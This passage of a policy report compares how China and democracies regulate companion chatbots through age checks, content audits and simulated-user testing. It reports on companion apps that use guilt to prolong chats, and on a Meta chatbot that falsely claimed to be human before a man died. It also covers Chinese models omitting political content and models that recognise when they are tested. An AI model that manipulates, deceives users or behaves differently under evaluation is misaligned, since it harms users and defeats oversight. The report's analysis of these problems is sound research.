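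China has the infrastructure to identify nearly every adult who opens an account, but one of its largest companies still relied partly on children to identify themselves as minors. The Measures were new when Maoxiang updated its policy, so regulators may still require stricter checks. But the infrastructure only helps if companies have to use it, and it can't by itself show who is using the phone.

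### What China's gaming limits achieved

Video games offer better evidence because China has used identity checks to limit minors' play for years. From November 2019, companies could let under-18s play online games for at most 90 minutes a day, or three hours on public holidays, and never between 10 pm and 8 am. Since September 2021, minors have been allowed to play only from 8 to 9 pm on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays.

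The largest study of the 2019 limits found no sign that they worked. In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment*, Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) analysed anonymous records from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games. The records covered 7 billion hours of play in China across 2.4 billion player profiles, from 11 weeks before the limits to 11 weeks after. The researchers defined heavy play as more than four hours a day on six days of a week.

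The share of profiles playing heavily in an average week rose slightly, from 0.77 to 0.88 percent, making the odds of heavy play 1.14 times as high as before. The researchers had decided in advance that any change smaller than twofold was too small to matter, and many other countries saw similar or larger rises over the same weeks. The researchers also found no reduction among 10,000 profiles that had played in every week of the study. When they repeated the main analysis for the period around September 2021, heavy play rose from 0.44 to 0.59 percent.

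However, the records did not include players' ages, and the limits applied only to minors. Tencent, China's largest games company, reported that minors accounted for 6.4 percent of the time people spent on its games in China in September 2020. If minors made up a similar share of the heavy players in the Unity data, and the limits had stopped all of them, the number of heavy players would have fallen by only about 6.4 percent. This is much smaller than a twofold change, and smaller than the ordinary variation the researchers saw in other countries.

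Zendle and colleagues call the missing ages a key limitation but still think the most plausible explanation is that the policy was ineffective. That seems too strong, because they found only that the limits did not noticeably change total playing time for all ages combined, mostly in games from small developers. A study of this design could easily have missed a large effect on children.

In its results for the third quarter of 2021, Tencent reported that minors accounted for 0.7 percent of playing time in its games that September, down from 6.4 percent a year earlier. This suggests that minors were playing less, but Tencent can count only the minors it has identified, and a boy who plays on his grandfather's account is counted as an adult.

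Surveys avoid this problem by asking the children. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time*, questioned 459 rural adolescents in September 2021 and twice more over the following year. Average play fell from 3.5 to 2.6 hours a week among the third whose answers suggested smartphone addiction, and from 2.7 to 2.4 hours among the others.

The researchers credit the policy, but their evidence is weak. They had no comparison group and no earlier measurement, because they began the survey in the month the stricter limits took effect. The first group's addiction scores also fell steeply while the others' rose slightly, which is partly what one would expect when researchers retest people chosen for unusually high scores.

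Answers to the same survey varied too much for everyone to have kept to the limit of three hours of play in an ordinary week. Yang and colleagues cite national figures showing that about 24.5 percent of minors played for three hours or more a week in 2022, down from 32 percent in 2021. This is the closest available measure of evasion, but it is rough because some of those children may have been playing offline games, which the limits don't cover.

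*The impact of the world's first regulatory, multi-setting intervention on sedentary behaviour* is a larger study of Chinese rules that covered schoolwork as well as screens. It followed the same children over time, but only in one region, and it can't isolate the effect of identity checks on games because the rules were introduced together.

The studies suggest that the 2021 limits somewhat reduced minors' play, mainly on large companies' services, and that perhaps a quarter of minors exceeded the limits. Zendle and colleagues point out that their data covered over a million games, probably from tens of thousands of companies, many too small to check ages reliably. Limits on companion chatbots could also work mainly on large companies' services if small developers can build chatbots cheaply on other companies' models.

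### South Korea's real-name law

South Korea, a democracy, built similar controls and later withdrew some of them. The controls were possible because every citizen has a resident registration number, which websites routinely used in the 2000s to confirm identity.

In July 2007 the South Korean government began requiring large websites to verify people's identities before they could post. It hoped to reduce abusive comments, which many Koreans blamed for the suicides of several celebrities. People could still post under a nickname, but the site had to keep their identity on record. In 2009 the government extended the duty from the largest portals and news sites to any site with more than 100,000 visitors a day. Google turned off uploads and comments on the Korean version of YouTube instead of complying.

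The law had little effect on abuse. In a widely reported official count, abusive comments fell from 13.9 percent of the total before the law to 13.0 percent a year later. The researcher Daegon Cho, who analysed individual users' comments, reported in 2011 a statistically significant overall fall in swearing and similar behaviour. The law may therefore have reduced abuse, but by much less than its supporters had hoped.

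South Korea's real-name rule also created an unforeseen security risk, because sites that had to verify identities built up large collections of personal data. In July 2011, hackers stole the details of about 35 million users from SK Communications, which ran the Nate portal and the social network Cyworld. The country had about 50 million people at the time.

On 23 August 2012 the Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the law. It accepted that reducing abuse was a legitimate aim but held that the law restricted freedom of expression, including anonymous speech, more than necessary. The law treated everyone who wanted to comment as a potential offender, even though the authorities could already trace offenders through their internet addresses, sites could remove illegal posts, and victims could sue or seek prosecution afterwards.

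The judges also found no evidence that illegal posts had fallen meaningfully. Users had moved to foreign sites that the law did not cover, which put Korean companies at a disadvantage, and people without a resident registration number struggled to post at all. The court held that the law also violated users' right to control their personal information, since sites had to store identities that thieves could steal.

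From November 2011, the gaming curfew known as the "Cinderella law" barred companies from providing online games to under-16s between midnight and 6 am. The Constitutional Court upheld it in 2014, so it ended instead through a political choice. By the time it ended, there was little evidence that it had helped. Zendle and colleagues cite an analysis of survey data suggesting that it had not reduced playing time, and Yang and colleagues note that internet use reportedly fell only in the first two years.

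Children had also moved to mobile games, which the curfew did not cover. The curfew became an embarrassment in 2021, when Minecraft, a building game popular with young children, was restricted to adults in South Korea because Microsoft's account system did not apply the curfew separately. Parliament repealed the law that November. Parents can still ask games companies to set hours for their children, as they could while the curfew was in force.

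South Korea still requires games companies to verify their users' identities, and the Constitutional Court upheld that duty in 2015. The difference between the two rulings suggests that judges may accept identity checks for playing games but reject them for taking part in public debate. Companion chatbots are hard to classify this way because conversations with them are not public debate, but people tell them things they would say only anonymously.

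The Korean case is strong evidence that democracies can build real-name systems. South Korea ran one for five years and stopped because a court found that its large harms outweighed its small benefits. A Chinese user who objects to China's system on the same grounds cannot get a court to end it.

### What American courts allow

American courts long tended to reject online age checks on constitutional grounds, because the checks burden adults who want to read lawful material. The Supreme Court changed course on 27 June 2025 in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, voting six to three to uphold a Texas law that requires websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors.

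The outcome depended on how strictly the Court examined the law. Under strict scrutiny, the government must use the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling aim, and few laws survive. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important aim without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. It reasoned that minors have no right to see material that is obscene for them, so the state may ask adults to prove their age, and that this burdens adults only incidentally. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, would have applied strict scrutiny because the law directly burdens speech that adults have a right to see.

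*Paxton* clearly supports age checks on chatbots that engage in sexual role-play, but it offers much less support for age checks on companion chatbots in general. A character that tells a lonely 16-year-old it missed her may be bad for her, but the message is not obscene. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors and refused to let states create new categories of speech that they may keep from children.

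Since *Paxton*, courts have let some age-check laws take effect and blocked others. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce age checks on social media while a challenge continued, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. That December a federal judge in Texas blocked a law requiring app stores to verify every user's age, comparing it to making bookshops check every customer's age at the door. Texas appealed the ruling.

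Courts also haven't settled whether a chatbot's words count as speech. In May 2025, the judge in the Florida case against Character.AI declined to hold, at that early stage, that they do. If they don't, legislators will have much more freedom, though users could still argue that an age check burdens their own speech.

### The GUARD Act

The GUARD Act is the most demanding proposal in Congress. The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), as amended, would ban AI companions for everyone under 18. On the day it took effect, companies would have to freeze every existing companion account until the user proved they were an adult. New users would have to prove this when they signed up, and companies would have to repeat the check periodically.

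The bill accepts government ID, a credit card or similar bank record, or a device or app store account whose owner has already shown ID. It also accepts any other "commercially reasonable method" that can determine whether a user is an adult. Ticking a box or typing a birth date would not be enough.

EFF, an American digital rights group, objects that these methods tie people's conversations to their identities, and that millions of Americans lack current ID or an account at a major bank. The objection about access is hard to answer, because adults without ID may be poorer and more isolated than average, and so more likely to want an AI companion. But EFF overstates the objection about identity, because the last category allows a method that never reveals a name.

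The bill's privacy rules are fairly strict on paper. Companies could collect only the minimum data needed, could not share it with any other entity, and would have to delete it once they no longer needed it to verify age or "maintain compliance". The compliance exception weakens the deletion rule, because a company facing a lawsuit over an underage user will want to keep proof of every check it made.

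The GUARD Act's rule stays at level 2 because no official has to see who uses a companion. But it is stricter for teenagers than China's rule. A 16-year-old in China may talk to a companion that isn't a virtual partner or relative, while the GUARD Act would bar a 16-year-old from using any companion, even if their parents approved.

By mid-November 2026 the bill had not passed. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) describes senators trying to pass child-protection measures as part of the annual defence bill, but the measure already in the proposed text concerned lawsuits over sexual exploitation. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) argues that legislators are copying ineffective measures from social media, including age verification, and should give parents better controls instead. Parental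 controls help families who use them, but not children whose parents don't know the app exists.

### Australia's codes and California's device signals

Australia has required age checks for some companion chatbots since 9 March 2026, under industry codes that its online safety regulator, eSafety, registered in September 2025. If a companion chatbot can produce sexually explicit material or certain other content unsuitable for children, its provider must check that users are adults before giving them access. Providers can choose among several methods, including ID, credit cards and face-based age estimates. Those that don't comply face penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

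The Australian duty depends on what the chatbot can produce, while the GUARD Act would restrict emotional companionship itself. An Australian company whose chatbot can't produce the restricted material has much less reason to check anyone's age. Regulators can use the chatbot to test whether it can produce that material.

California's Digital Age Assurance Act, signed in October 2025, uses a much lighter method. From 1 January 2027, when someone sets up a phone or computer, the operating system must ask for the user's age or date of birth. It then sends apps one of four signals: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. A developer who receives the signal is treated as knowing the user's age.

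Nobody has to show ID, so the age is still unverified. But a parent will often enter it when giving a child their first phone, and will seldom have a reason to lie. A teenager who sets up a device alone can enter any age. Even so, the age signal could make California's other chatbot rules more effective with very little loss of privacy, because many of them apply only when a company knows that a user is a minor.

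### How accurate age estimates are

Face-based age estimates are popular because they need no documents. The US standards agency NIST tested six algorithms in 2024. The best had an average error of 3.1 years on one set of photographs, down from 4.3 years for the best in 2014. Errors were usually larger for women's faces.

An average error of three years matters a lot near the age limit. The table assumes that errors average 3.1 years, follow a bell curve and are too high as often as too low.

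| True age | Share judged 18 or over | Share judged 25 or over |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 30% | 1% |
| 22 | 85% | 22% |
| 30 | over 99% | 90% |

If a company admits everyone who looks 18, it lets in nearly a third of 16-year-olds. Many companies therefore require people to look well over 18 and ask everyone else for further proof. Yoti, a British company that sells such checks, reported in 2025 that its software judged 99.3 percent of 13- to 17-year-olds to be under 25. But at that threshold, most 22-year-olds would also have to show a document. Face estimates spare older adults from showing ID, but young adults, who are the adults most likely to use companion apps, still have to show it.

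In January 2026, OpenAI began widely introducing a system that estimates users' ages from signals such as how long an account has existed, when the person is usually active and what age they have given. According to Just Security, users judged likely to be under 18 may get a version of ChatGPT with less graphic content and no romantic role-play. When the estimate is uncertain, the system also uses the teenage version, and an adult can correct the mistake with a selfie or an ID through Persona, an outside company.

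The Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 that OpenAI's system had at one point classed about 12 percent of minors as adults, which would give them the adult version. That error rate is much better than a typed birth date's, but high for a rule that bans minors outright. OpenAI has not published the share of adults it wrongly treats as teenagers, so it is hard to say how many people send Persona a picture of their face.

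### Identity checks that no law required

OpenAI built this system before any American law required it to. Character.AI, which was facing several lawsuits, went further in November 2025. It barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters and introduced age checks to enforce the ban. The games platform Roblox told Mollenkamp that it requires age checks for chat and puts users under 16 in accounts with stricter settings.

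AI companies also check identity for reasons unrelated to children. Since April 2025, OpenAI has required some developers to verify their identity with government ID before they can use its most advanced models, partly to prevent misuse. Anthropic began asking some Claude users for an ID and a selfie in April 2026.

Private companies in democracies are introducing, one service at a time, some of the identity checks that China's Cybersecurity Law requires. Their checks are narrower, and an adult who objects can usually switch to a competitor, but there will be fewer alternatives if every large company adopts the same check. Nor are the data safer because a private company holds them. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had obtained ID photographs of about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to appeal a decision about their age.

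### Proving age without revealing identity

Cryptography can remove much of this risk. The European Commission released the first version of an age verification app in July 2025 and declared it technically ready in April 2026. The app lets someone prove to a website that they are over 18 without giving their name or date of birth.

The process begins with an issuer that already knows the person's age, such as a government agency or a bank. The person's phone creates a pair of matching keys, one secret and one public. After checking the person's age, the issuer digitally signs a credential containing the entry "over 18" and the phone's public key, then sends it to the phone. Any change to the credential makes the signature invalid.

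When a website asks for proof of age, it sends the phone a random challenge. The phone signs the challenge with its secret key and returns it with the credential. The website checks the issuer's signature to confirm that the credential is genuine, and the phone's signature to confirm that the credential wasn't copied from another phone. The issuer plays no part in this exchange, so it does not learn which website the person visited.

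Websites could still use the issuer's signature to track or identify people, because each signature is a unique string of digits. Two websites that received the same signature could tell that they had the same visitor. If a website gave the signature to the issuer, the issuer could look up the person's name. The app reduces the first risk by collecting a batch of credentials and using each only once, but an issuer that keeps copies could still help a website identify a visitor.

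A zero-knowledge proof solves both problems. It is a way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing the facts that make it true, and the app's specification provides for one. The phone in effect proves this statement:

"I know a credential c, an issuer's signature s and a phone signature t such that

Verify(issuer's public key, c, s) = true,

c contains 'over 18' and a phone key k, and

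Verify(k, the website's challenge, t) = true."

The website learns that such values exist but never receives c, s, k or t, so it has nothing to compare with another website's records or send to the issuer.

The website's operator still learns that the visitor is an adult, and may learn which country's issuer vouched for them. The operator also sees the visitor's internet address and everything they write to a chatbot, which may well include their name. The issuer knows that the person asked for a proof of age, but not why. The proof shows only that an adult's phone was used, so a child who can unlock a parent's phone may pass. Strong privacy makes this kind of misuse harder to police, because an operator who can't link proofs to each other can't tell when one adult has supplied them for many children.

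The European design and China's network number both hide people's names from companies and depend on the state's identity records. But China's police ministry runs the service that confirms each sign-up, while a European issuer gives a person the credential and is not involved when they use it. A democracy can therefore use state records to check that someone is an adult without letting the state learn who talks to a chatbot.

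However, an age proof can't do everything that China requires registration to do. It can stop a 15-year-old from using a virtual girlfriend, but it doesn't include a guardian's name or phone number.

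## Content audits, filings and inspection of conversations

A ban on encouraging suicide protects adults and children alike, so a regulator can enforce it without knowing who is using the chatbot, but someone still has to check what the chatbot says. A content audit checks training data, model outputs or stored conversations against a list of forbidden or required content. It intrudes on users only if the auditor looks at their conversations.

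Training data is the text, images and other material a model learned from. The outputs here are the model's answers to an examiner's prepared questions. An auditor can examine both without seeing anything a user wrote, so in principle these audits are at level 0 and need only supervisory power over the company.

Singer and Sheehan noted that almost all Chinese AI companies keep training their models on what users write. Someone who draws a random sample of that training data may therefore read a stranger's chats.

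### Filing, assessment and inspection in China

China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms give a company ten working days from launch to file with the CAC what its service does, what type of algorithm it uses and what its own assessment of the algorithm found. Lawyers at Han Kun explain that this duty applies to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise society, which officials could take to include most public chatbots. Article 26 of the Interim Measures requires companion providers to file under the same rules. Latham & Watkins seem to read the article as covering only companies that already had to file, though it contains no such limit.

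The provider must also send the provincial CAC office a security assessment when it launches a service, adds companion functions to an existing one, makes a major change, or passes 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. It must do the same when there is a risk to national security or the public interest, and the CAC can order an assessment at any time.

Most of what Article 23 requires in the report is about the company, including its crisis procedure, how it handles complaints and how it corrects known problems. The company can compile the figures on users, including their ages, from its accounts, and the regulator receives only totals.

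Provincial officials review the reports each year. They can also order a company that skipped its assessment to do one, and can inspect its premises. The Measures do not say what inspectors may examine on site. Article 29 obliges providers to give lawful inspections "necessary support and assistance", in Geopolitechs' translation, and an inspector could cite this when asking to see conversations. Inspectors might need to see them to check how often a crisis procedure failed last month, but not to check that the procedure exists.

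App stores have to verify the paperwork, and Apple was still building its part of the system four months after the Measures took effect. TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026) describes a new page where developers of chatbots and other AI apps submit their filing details and assessment reports. Developers must provide this information when they submit a new app, and have until 31 January 2027 to provide it for existing apps. Apple can do this check without reading any conversations, but the check cannot show whether the assessment was any good.

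### How the national standard tests a model

The tests come from a national standard for generative AI services, in force since 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a full translation as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group, headed "socialist core values", includes inciting people to subvert the state, harming the national image and separatism, along with terrorism, pornography and false information. The second covers discrimination and the third commercial violations. The fourth covers violations of other people's rights, including endangering someone's physical or mental health, which is the closest entry to encouraging suicide. The fifth covers inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as psychological counselling.

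The provider writes its own set of at least 2,000 test questions and updates it at least once a month. The provider also needs two smaller sets, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer.

| What the assessor checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
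| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to the main test questions | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a set of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a set of at least 500 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The 90 percent mark applies to all the risks together. Only 20 of the 2,000 main questions have to concern physical or mental health. With that minimum, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 10 of them, and a model could answer all 10 dangerously and still score 99 percent.

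At least 150 of the main questions, or 7.5 percent, must be about subversion, national security or separatism, so a model could also fail all of those and still pass. But it would probably fail the refusal test, where at least 60 of 500 questions, or 12 percent, must be about the same subjects and the model may miss only 5 percent. The refusal test does not have to include any questions about endangering someone's physical or mental health. The minimum requirements therefore protect the state's political concerns better than they protect a suicidal user, although a careful company would test suicide much more thoroughly, and Article 8 of the Measures forbids encouraging it whatever the score.

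The standard is formally voluntary, and CSET doubts that regulators can enforce its stricter parts on companies that release new models so quickly. But officials use it when they register and evaluate services, so a company that ignored it would take a considerable risk.

Jeffrey Ding predicted in ChinAI that the regulators would weaken the core socialist values requirement for training data because such close scrutiny would be very hard to carry out. Sampling makes it more workable than Ding expected, since a person has to judge only a few thousand items and the data can pass with up to 4 percent of them found unacceptable. The regulators did drop an earlier proposal for a blacklist of data sources while drafting the standard.

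The standard also requires providers to screen what users type, using keywords or classifiers, and to suspend users who keep entering "illegal or unhealthy information". This is monitoring at level 1. The assessor checks compliance by reading the company's documents and interviewing its monitoring staff, and does not have to read users' messages. A model that runs on the user's own device must come with a security module that keeps logs and can either upload them or export them on the device. Uploading the logs would remove much of the privacy that local processing provides.

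### Political refusals and omissions

Researchers outside China test models much as Chinese assessors do, but to learn what the models omit. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused 36 percent of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused less than 3 percent. When the Chinese models did answer, their answers tended to be shorter and contain more mistakes. One described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

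It is hard to tell whether an error like that is censorship or a gap in the model's training data, since censored text may not mention Liu. But the Chinese models also refused more often when the questions were in English, which suggests that their makers adjusted them deliberately. Newer versions have replaced the models in the study, so its exact percentages may no longer hold.

Omissions are harder to measure, because the researcher has to know what the model could have included. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) addresses this by studying DeepSeek's R1 model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The study compares the reasoning with the final answer for 646 politically sensitive prompts. Material on government accountability, transparency and collective action often appeared in the reasoning but was omitted or reworded in the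 answer.

Users usually can't tell when a chatbot has left a paragraph out, whereas they can see a refusal. The national standard may encourage omissions. A model fails if it refuses more than 5 percent of the questions it should answer, and those questions must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so the safest way to pass is to answer them blandly. Neither study shows that the audits caused what it found, because Chinese companies have plenty of other reasons to avoid political trouble.

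### Separating suicide tests from political tests

An examiner can use the same software to test whether a model encourages suicide and whether it criticises the Communist Party, changing only the questions and the marking instructions. Another country could therefore technically copy the Chinese method and leave out the political questions. This would be fairly easy because the risks are listed by number.

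CSET notes in its introduction to another Chinese document, the draft *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, that the draft defines safety to include both people's physical safety and the censorship of criticism of Party rule. In China, the same regulator receives the results of safety tests and censorship tests, and a company cannot refuse either one.

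The two aims can also conflict in a single conversation. Suppose a woman tells her companion chatbot that she wants to die because the police have detained her brother for protesting. Good crisis support means letting her talk about it, but a political filter may block the topic when she writes "protesting". A model trained to satisfy both rules might give her a hotline number without mentioning her brother.

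A democracy that adopted such tests would have to guard against later additions to the list. A minister who already had a working test for suicide content could add "misinformation about the government" with little extra work. The best protection is probably to write the permitted categories into legislation and publish the results for each one. The regulator could keep the current questions secret, so that companies couldn't train on them, and publish old questions after replacing them. Outsiders would then notice if questions about politics had been added. The law could also set a separate pass mark for each category, which would correct the weakness in China's pooled score.

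### The Alien Chat prosecution

Audits of data and test answers do not examine users' conversations, but a criminal case in Shanghai depended on them. The case concerned Alien Chat, a companion app that two developers put online in June 2023. *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the app used language models from abroad and that the developers had neither registered it nor carried out a security assessment. By April 2024 it had about 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of whom paid. The police arrested the developers that month after a user reported the app (Beijing News, 2026).

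The police then took a random sample of 150 paying users, examined 12,495 segments of their chats, and classed 3,618 (29 percent) as obscene. These came from 141 of the 150 users, according to the Yangtse Evening Post (2026). This is level 3 observation, and it reached people whom nobody had accused of anything. Some users also gave testimony, so investigators must have known who at least a few of them were.

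In September 2025 a district court convicted the developers of producing obscene material for profit, sentencing one to four years and the other to 18 months. Much of its reasoning concerned the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The developers' prompt told the model that explicit sexual content was allowed and that morality and law need not constrain it. The defence replied that the developers had wanted livelier and more emotional conversations, and that the foreign models tended to produce sexual material anyway. The defence lawyer, Zhou Xiaoyang, asked who had been harmed, since the chats were one-to-one and users had steered them. South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026) also quotes Yan Erpeng, a law professor who argued that the developers had at most helped users to generate the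 material. He questioned punishing helpers when the users themselves faced no charge.

The prosecutors and the two courts each classified the crime differently. The prosecutors charged the developers with disseminating obscene material. The district court accepted that private chats did not count as dissemination and convicted them of producing it instead. The appeal court held hearings in January and May 2026 and ruled on 3 December. It changed the offence to producing and disseminating obscene material and upheld both sentences. If the court meant that a chatbot disseminates material by sending it to one person who asked for it, then Chinese law treats a companion chatbot's messages much more like publishing than private conversation.

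The police might have been able to show what the app did without the chats, by reading the system prompt and opening an account, as an inspector would. But they needed real conversations to count the obscene items, and the offence depends partly on quantity. The district court relied on that count, the number of members and the money earned, all of which far exceeded the threshold for a crime. A rule against instructing a model to produce such content would have required much less intrusion to enforce.

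The case probably also increased monitoring by companies. The district court faulted the developers for reviewing only the descriptions of characters and not what users typed or what the model replied. The South China Morning Post cites reports that some other companies had lengthened their lists of sensitive words and strengthened their filters since the arrests. 绥滨县人民检察院's *将AI虚拟恋人异化为批量制黄工具，6人被判刑* (2026), an account of a similar prosecution published by a county prosecutor's office in north-eastern China, describes six people sentenced over a "virtual lover" app that had generated tens of thousands of obscene images.

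### Audits and inquiries in democracies

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create, including risks to minors and to mental wellbeing, and to pay an independent firm to audit their compliance every year. They must also consider risks to freedom of expression, so a service that suppressed political opinions would have to account for that. The auditors can demand data and enter premises, but the company chooses and pays them, which gives them some reason to be lenient. Most companion apps are far too small to qualify, and it is unsettled whether they count as platforms.

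The AI Act comes closer to China's filings. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document how they trained and tested them, and publish a summary of the training data. Those with the most capable models must also report serious incidents and run adversarial tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The European Commission can demand the documentation and evaluate a model itself. European officials can therefore examine much the same things as a Chinese assessor, but the Act has no list of political opinions that models must avoid.

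The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) doesn't need a chatbot law to demand information from companies. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from engagement, approve characters, test for harm before and after launch, enforce age limits and use what people tell their chatbots. It used a power to study an industry without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. A company can answer all of these questions with policies, test results and totals. Just Security fairly complains that the inquiry has produced little, but the orders show that an American regulator can ask most of the questions in Article 23.

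The FTC has since opened an investigation that could lead to penalties. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency had subpoenaed the two companies over possible consumer protection violations. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios.

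From 1 July 2027, California's SB 243 will require companion chatbot operators to tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service, and to describe their protocols for suicidal users. The reports must not contain personal information, and the office must publish the data. The operator has to detect suicidal messages, at level 1, but the state learns only the number of referrals. A low number may mean that few users are suicidal or that the operator detects them poorly, and an official would have to test the chatbot to find out which.

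### Content rules that American courts would block

Large parts of Article 8 would be unconstitutional in the United States no matter how an agency enforced them. Under the First Amendment, the government can almost never ban speech because of the opinion it expresses, so it could not punish speech for harming national honour or contradicting core socialist values. The government generally cannot make people profess official beliefs either, as the Supreme Court held in 1943 when it let schoolchildren refuse to salute the flag. A ban on "rumours" would also fail in most cases, since the Court refused in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) to deny statements protection merely because they are false. Even advocacy of lawbreaking is protected unless the speaker intends to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed.

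Users could object too. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law under which the post office held back foreign "communist political propaganda" until the addressee asked for it. The readers' own rights were enough to invalidate the law. So even if courts decide that a chatbot's words are not its maker's speech, users could argue that they have a right to receive them.

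Legislators can ban obscenity, true threats and fraud, and can usually require plain factual statements such as "you are talking to an AI". Encouraging suicide is harder to ban. William Melchert-Dinkel, a former nurse in Minnesota, posed online as a suicidal young woman and urged people to kill themselves. In his case, the state's Supreme Court in 2014 struck down the parts of the law that banned "encouraging" and "advising" suicide, and kept only the ban on "assisting" it. A law against chatbots that encourage suicide might survive as a product safety rule, particularly if it covered only replies to users in crisis.

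Reporting duties can also fail in court. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and misinformation, because it thought the law forced them to take positions on controversial subjects. SB 243's count of crisis referrals is much more neutral, so it has a better chance of surviving a challenge.

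None of these obstacles comes from a lack of surveillance capacity. An American agency could test a model for political loyalty with a few thousand questions and no user data, but the courts would stop it because of what it was testing for. European countries have somewhat more freedom to restrict speech. Germany, for example, bans Holocaust denial and could check whether a chatbot engages in it.

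### Testing with simulated users

The national standard mostly uses single prepared questions, which are a poor way to test a companion chatbot that people talk to for months. A better test uses a simulated user. The tester describes a character, such as a lonely student whose messages grow darker over several weeks, and a language model talks to the chatbot as that character. Another model scores the chatbot's replies against written criteria, and people check a sample of the scores.

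Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School used such simulated users in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). A language model chatted with popular companion apps and then said goodbye. About 37 percent of the time, the app responded with guilt, hints that the user was about to miss something, or similar tactics to prolong the conversation. The researchers obtained this figure without reading anyone's private conversations, and a regulator could repeat the test after every update. Similar tests might be possible on the state-backed "sandbox" platforms for companion services that Article 28 of the Interim Measures provides for.

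Simulation is particularly useful for rare failures, because it is cheap to repeat. Suppose a chatbot mishandles one in every 1,000 conversations with a suicidal user, and that each test is independent. The chance of seeing at least one failure in n tests is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

With 1,000 tests this is about 63 percent, and with 3,000 about 95 percent. A regulator could run 3,000 simulated conversations quickly, but finding 3,000 real ones would mean searching a great many people's messages.

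The result depends on how realistic the simulated user is. Language models tend to write more clearly than people in distress, and they may leave out the slang or private jokes that confuse a real detector. The chatbot may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could tell tests from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could.

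A company might cheat, as Volkswagen did when it programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests. Regulators should therefore test without warning, from accounts that look ordinary. Identity checks make this harder. If an app demands a verified ID, an outside researcher can't easily pose as a 15-year-old, and a regulator would need false identities that the company couldn't detect.

Even a perfect simulation leaves out how often the problem arises. The number of people a chatbot fails is roughly

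number of users in the situation × share of those cases it handles badly.

Tests can estimate the second figure, but the first has to come from real use, for instance from company totals like those California will collect. Simulated users also can't become dependent, so tests with them can show that a companion pleads with users to stay, but not whether the pleading harms real people.

To study how dependence develops and check whether the simulated messages resemble real ones, researchers need conversations from real people, but they can ask volunteers to share them. Many chatbots let users download their conversations, and Article 16 of the Interim Measures gives Chinese users the right to copy theirs. The sample would be skewed, because people who are ashamed of what they told a chatbot are less likely to share it.

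## Safeguards that work without watching users

Regulators can use tests with simulated users to enforce a law only if the law specifies how the chatbot should behave. This report calls such a rule a design duty, meaning a rule about how a company builds its product or how the product behaves, which officials can check by testing the product. Some design duties are at level 0, where nobody sees anything about real users. Others are at level 1, because the company's software has to detect something about a session, such as its length or a suicidal message, though nobody needs to know whose session it is.

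### Telling users that they are talking to a machine

The rule that chatbots must disclose that they are AI is among the easiest to check. An inspector opens an account, looks for the notice and asks the chatbot whether it is human. The inspector should also ask during a romantic role-play, when a chatbot playing a person is most likely to say yes.

A chatbot's false answer can be dangerous. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a cognitively impaired 76-year-old man had died after falling on his way to meet a Meta chatbot. The chatbot had assured him it was a real woman and given him an address.

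Most people who seek out a companion app already know they are talking to a machine, and reminding them may do little or even hurt. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue this in a February 2026 opinion paper, which UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises. People often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip. Confiding usually makes people feel closer to the listener, so a reminder that the listener is a machine could strengthen the attachment. It could also make an isolated person lonelier by pointing out that their main source of comfort isn't a person. The researchers worry most that a user might want to die in order to join the companion, a wish that one young person who died by suicide expressed in their last message.

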